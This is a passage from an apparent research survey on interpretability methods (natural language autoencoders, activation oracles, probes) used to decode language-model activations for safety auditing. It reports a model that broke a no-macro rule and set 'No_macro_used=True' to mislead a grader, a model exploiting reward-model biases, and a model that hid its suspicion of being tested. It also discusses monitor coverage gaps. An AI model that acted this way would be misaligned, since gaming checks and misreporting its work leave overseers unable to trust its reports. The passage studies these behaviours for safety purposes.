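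The clearest safety example comes from Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added the variable "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader. A word list might have contained "grader" and "mislead", but a reader would have had to guess how they were connected.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an NLA to an automated investigator that had to find out why a model behaved strangely. The model was a version of the one Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. With the NLA, the investigator could discover, even without access to the training data, that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual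 habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the investigator could search. When it could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents about the biases, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it mostly looked at the later stages instead, and the NLA helped. The NLA's output also depended on which layer it read. An NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the network produced terms related to reward models, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases.

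Sentence decoders can also leave things out. In a study of whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, researchers used a sentence decoder called an NLA to describe the model's activations at 50 random tokens from each response. On ten of sixteen evaluations, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any. In the blackmail test, however, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own words. Even right next to the words in which the model called the scenario a test, the descriptions did not mention a test.

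### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model is aware it is being evaluated. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), who coined the term, found that an oracle answered questions better if it was first trained on a general task that involved turning activations into text.

Researchers need training questions with known answers. For example, they can instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics and record its activations later in the conversation. The oracle then learns to answer questions about the conversation from one of those activations. This works only for properties that researchers can establish in some other way, so detecting an unfamiliar goal depends on the oracle generalising beyond its training.

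Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a trained verbalizer makes a good starting point for an oracle. It did better than a model without such training, but so did a model trained on the simpler task of reproducing up to 50 tokens of the text before the activation. The simpler training often worked just as well with less compute, although two of the oracles that started from it ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the text instead.

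In the customer service example, a researcher could ask an oracle "Who is deceiving whom?" and get an answer that specifies the roles. But the question implies that someone is deceiving someone, and the oracle might just name the more likely culprit. Rewording a question changed the oracles' scores in this study by up to 10%. On a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

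An unprompted description is better evidence in this respect. Nobody asked the verbalizer whether Opus 4.6 represented the user as Russian, so the description was not a plausible answer made up to fit that question.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The main objection to sentence decoders is that their fluent descriptions may include things that aren't in the activation. Like a brain decoder with a strong prior, the verbalizer has learned which statements usually go together. It is also a capable language model, so it can make inferences that the original model never made.

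Suppose an activation records a dog, a man and a bite, but not who bit whom. The verbalizer writes "The dog bit the man" because that is more likely than the reverse. The reconstructor turns the sentence back into an activation that records only the dog, the man and the bite. The reconstruction matches the original perfectly, even though the sentence specifies who bit whom and the original activation does not.

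Now suppose the activation does record who bit whom, but this accounts for only 1% of the variance. If the verbalizer guesses the roles and the reconstructor ignores them, the FVE can still be 0.99. If the verbalizer always reverses the roles, the reconstructor can learn to reverse them back, and the FVE can be 1. This is unlikely in practice because both models start with the ordinary meanings of words, but the training objective does not rule it out.

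Actual NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Since the J-space experiments showed that a small share of the variance can have a large effect, an NLA could miss something important while scoring well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some evidence that an NLA with a lower FVE can produce more useful descriptions. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller models throughout training, but it did best on four of the five tests of informativeness. The comparison is imperfect because the models themselves differ.

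### Tests for invention

Some invented statements are easy to catch because they are about the text the model read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract such claims from the descriptions and check them. False claims were common, especially about specific details. For instance, the NLA named a source that wasn't mentioned in a text about Korean historical records. Claims about the general theme were more often true, and most false claims were at least related to the text.

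The researchers then deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. As the reconstruction improved during training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

Repetition was a better guide, since true claims were more likely to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. But the same verbalizer generates all these descriptions from similar activations, so it may repeat a mistake.

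The two models could also develop a private code, in which words mean something different to the reconstructor than to a human reader. To test this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code based on exact wording or order. The descriptions could still contain false statements, because a false statement remains false when it is paraphrased or translated.

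All these tests check either the form of the descriptions or what they claim about the text. A claim that a model is planning to mislead a grader can't be checked against the text in the same way, so the researchers also looked for effects on behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers took a description that mentioned a planned rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and made related edits. They turned both versions into activations with the reconstructor and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

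The researchers made a second edit to check whether such edits simply promote the words they contain. The model had seen a function that rewarded even numbers, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. When they added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random change. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, so the edit seems to have changed something that influences the model's choice. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

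Neither edit tests whether a description states relations correctly, because both replace concepts instead of swapping their roles. A better test would use pairs of equally plausible sentences, such as "The doctor thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the doctor". Researchers could check whether the descriptions distinguish the two sentences, then swap the roles in a description and see whether the model's answers change to match.

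The audit of the reward-bias model also raises the question of where descriptions come from, because the verbalizer started as a copy of that model and its weights already contained what the model had learned about the biases. Its descriptions sometimes named the fictional study in which the biases appeared, even on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the NLA brought out this latent knowledge.

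That could help an auditor discover something dormant in the weights, but it would not show that the activation contained it. One could test this by taking activations from a model that never learned about the biases and giving them to the same verbalizer. If its output still mentioned the study, the information must have come from the verbalizer.

### Detecting a state without describing it

Probes and sparse autoencoders can detect a state without needing a word or sentence for it. But a probe needs labelled examples, and an autoencoder's features need interpreting afterwards and may not include the state.

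In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model whose units turn almost fully on or off in response to specific contexts. In the MLP layers, 78% of the inputs to these units were clear detectors, but only about half could be matched to a category of words, even with a tuned lens. The unmatched concepts were mostly abstract. The model was unusual because it was built to be readable, so these proportions may not apply to other models, but a clear detector evidently doesn't have to correspond to a word.

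Sentences can express more than single words can, including exact numbers and roles. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA can't currently reveal the shape of a representation or the algorithm a model uses. They also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of its own backdoor, even if a probe might detect it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, a project still in progress, Hao proposes an extension that would describe what happens between two layers instead of what is present at one.

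The computation these methods need also limits where researchers can use them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the preparation. Probes and word lists need far less computation, so a monitor could use them on every token and run the sentence decoder only on suspicious passages. But the decoder would then not be run on passages where the word list shows nothing suspicious.

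Ranking all these methods is hard because the studies used different models, prompts and scores. In *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to vocabulary-based decoders and related methods, mischief (2026) recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses that read a model's workspace, to show which tasks those lenses should do well on. Among the single-token lenses, the J++ lens did best in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, followed by the J-lens or the R-lens, depending on the model. The closest test to a comparison of word lists and sentence decoders is the one on six audit transcripts described earlier, whose answer key favoured the sentence decoder.
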